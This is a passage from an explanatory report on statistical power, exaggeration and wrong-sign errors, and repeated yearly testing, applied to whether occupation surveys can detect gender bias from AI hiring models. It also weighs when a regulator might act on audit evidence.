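$$\frac{\Phi(-1.96 - D/s)}{\Phi(-1.96 - D/s) + \Phi(-1.96 + D/s)} = \frac{0.011}{0.011 + 0.052} \approx 17\%$$

The denominator is the probability of any significant result, about 6%. The table shows the same calculation for both occupations and both surveys.

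| True change of one point | Chance of a significant result | Smallest significant change | Average exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, CPS | 6% | 5.8 points | 7.0 times | 17% |
| Programmers, ACS | 14% | 2.3 points | 2.9 times | 2% |
| Developers, CPS | 12% | 2.5 points | 3.1 times | 2% |
| Developers, ACS | 53% | 1.0 point | 1.4 times | Under 0.1% |

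Gelman and Carlin stress that the assumed true effect must come from evidence outside the data, because a significant estimate from a small sample is likely to be exaggerated. An assumed change of one point may be too large. If the true change among programmers were 0.2 points, a significant CPS result would exaggerate it by a factor of about 35 on average and have the wrong sign 42% of the time.

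*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these calculations have fewer uses than many researchers assume. It recommends testing against a minimum effect instead, and either correcting estimates for selection or reporting the smallest estimate that would have been significant. Gelman defends regular use of the calculations, particularly where people select results for significance, in a reply published with Lakens (2025) in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*. The dispute makes little difference for programmers, because the smallest significant estimate, 5.8 points, already shows that the CPS can't measure a one-point change.

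Selection also affects much stronger research designs. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) describes an analysis of 23,551 randomized medical trials. Among results with *p*-values between 0.001 and 0.05, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 90% of the time.

Checking the figures every year makes false alarms more likely. If nothing changes and an analyst compares each year from 2023 to 2030 with the same 2022 estimate, the chance of at least one significant difference is about 25%, assuming each year's sampling error is independent. The analyst could avoid this by choosing one comparison in advance or using a stricter threshold for the yearly checks.

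### Whether to act before the workforce changes

Patra and Jha distinguish a claim about evidence from a decision. A decision requires a list of possible actions and the cost of each kind of mistake, and a 5% significance test supplies neither. In the simplest case, acting makes sense when

$$p \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that a bias does harm, $L$ is the harm that the action would prevent, and $C$ is the cost of acting. If the harm is ten times the cost, a probability above 10% is enough.

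On average, the researchers Fitzgerald surveyed accepted a rate of missed effects 4.6 percentage points higher than the rate of false alarms. This may suit a journal that wants to avoid publishing false discoveries, but a regulator more worried about missing a real bias could reasonably choose the opposite balance.

A model can treat applicants unfairly without changing an occupation's makeup, which is the strongest argument for acting early. An audit can also find a bias before employers start using the model. The surveys are very unlikely to detect a bias of the size audits usually find, so waiting for survey evidence would usually mean never acting.

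Late corrections also take effect slowly. If employers completely removed a bias that had lowered women's share of the workforce, and 5% of workers were replaced each year, half of the gap would remain after 14 years.

The case for waiting is that audits may give a poor picture of actual hiring. Recruiters can offset a model's choices, and a new version that behaves differently may replace the model before a rule takes effect. Acting on an incomplete audit could also do harm. Some hiring tools have favored women in tests, so banning those tools to protect women could lower women's chances of being hired.

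These objections are stronger against expensive or permanent measures, such as a ban on AI screening, than against testing models before use, correcting clear differences in how they treat equivalent applications, and recording who applies and who gets hired. The latter measures are easier to reverse, and the records would help show whether a bias survives the rest of the hiring process. Before imposing a more expensive rule, a regulator could introduce a corrected model at randomly chosen employers and compare their hires with those of other employers. This would provide evidence much sooner than waiting for a change in the whole occupation.
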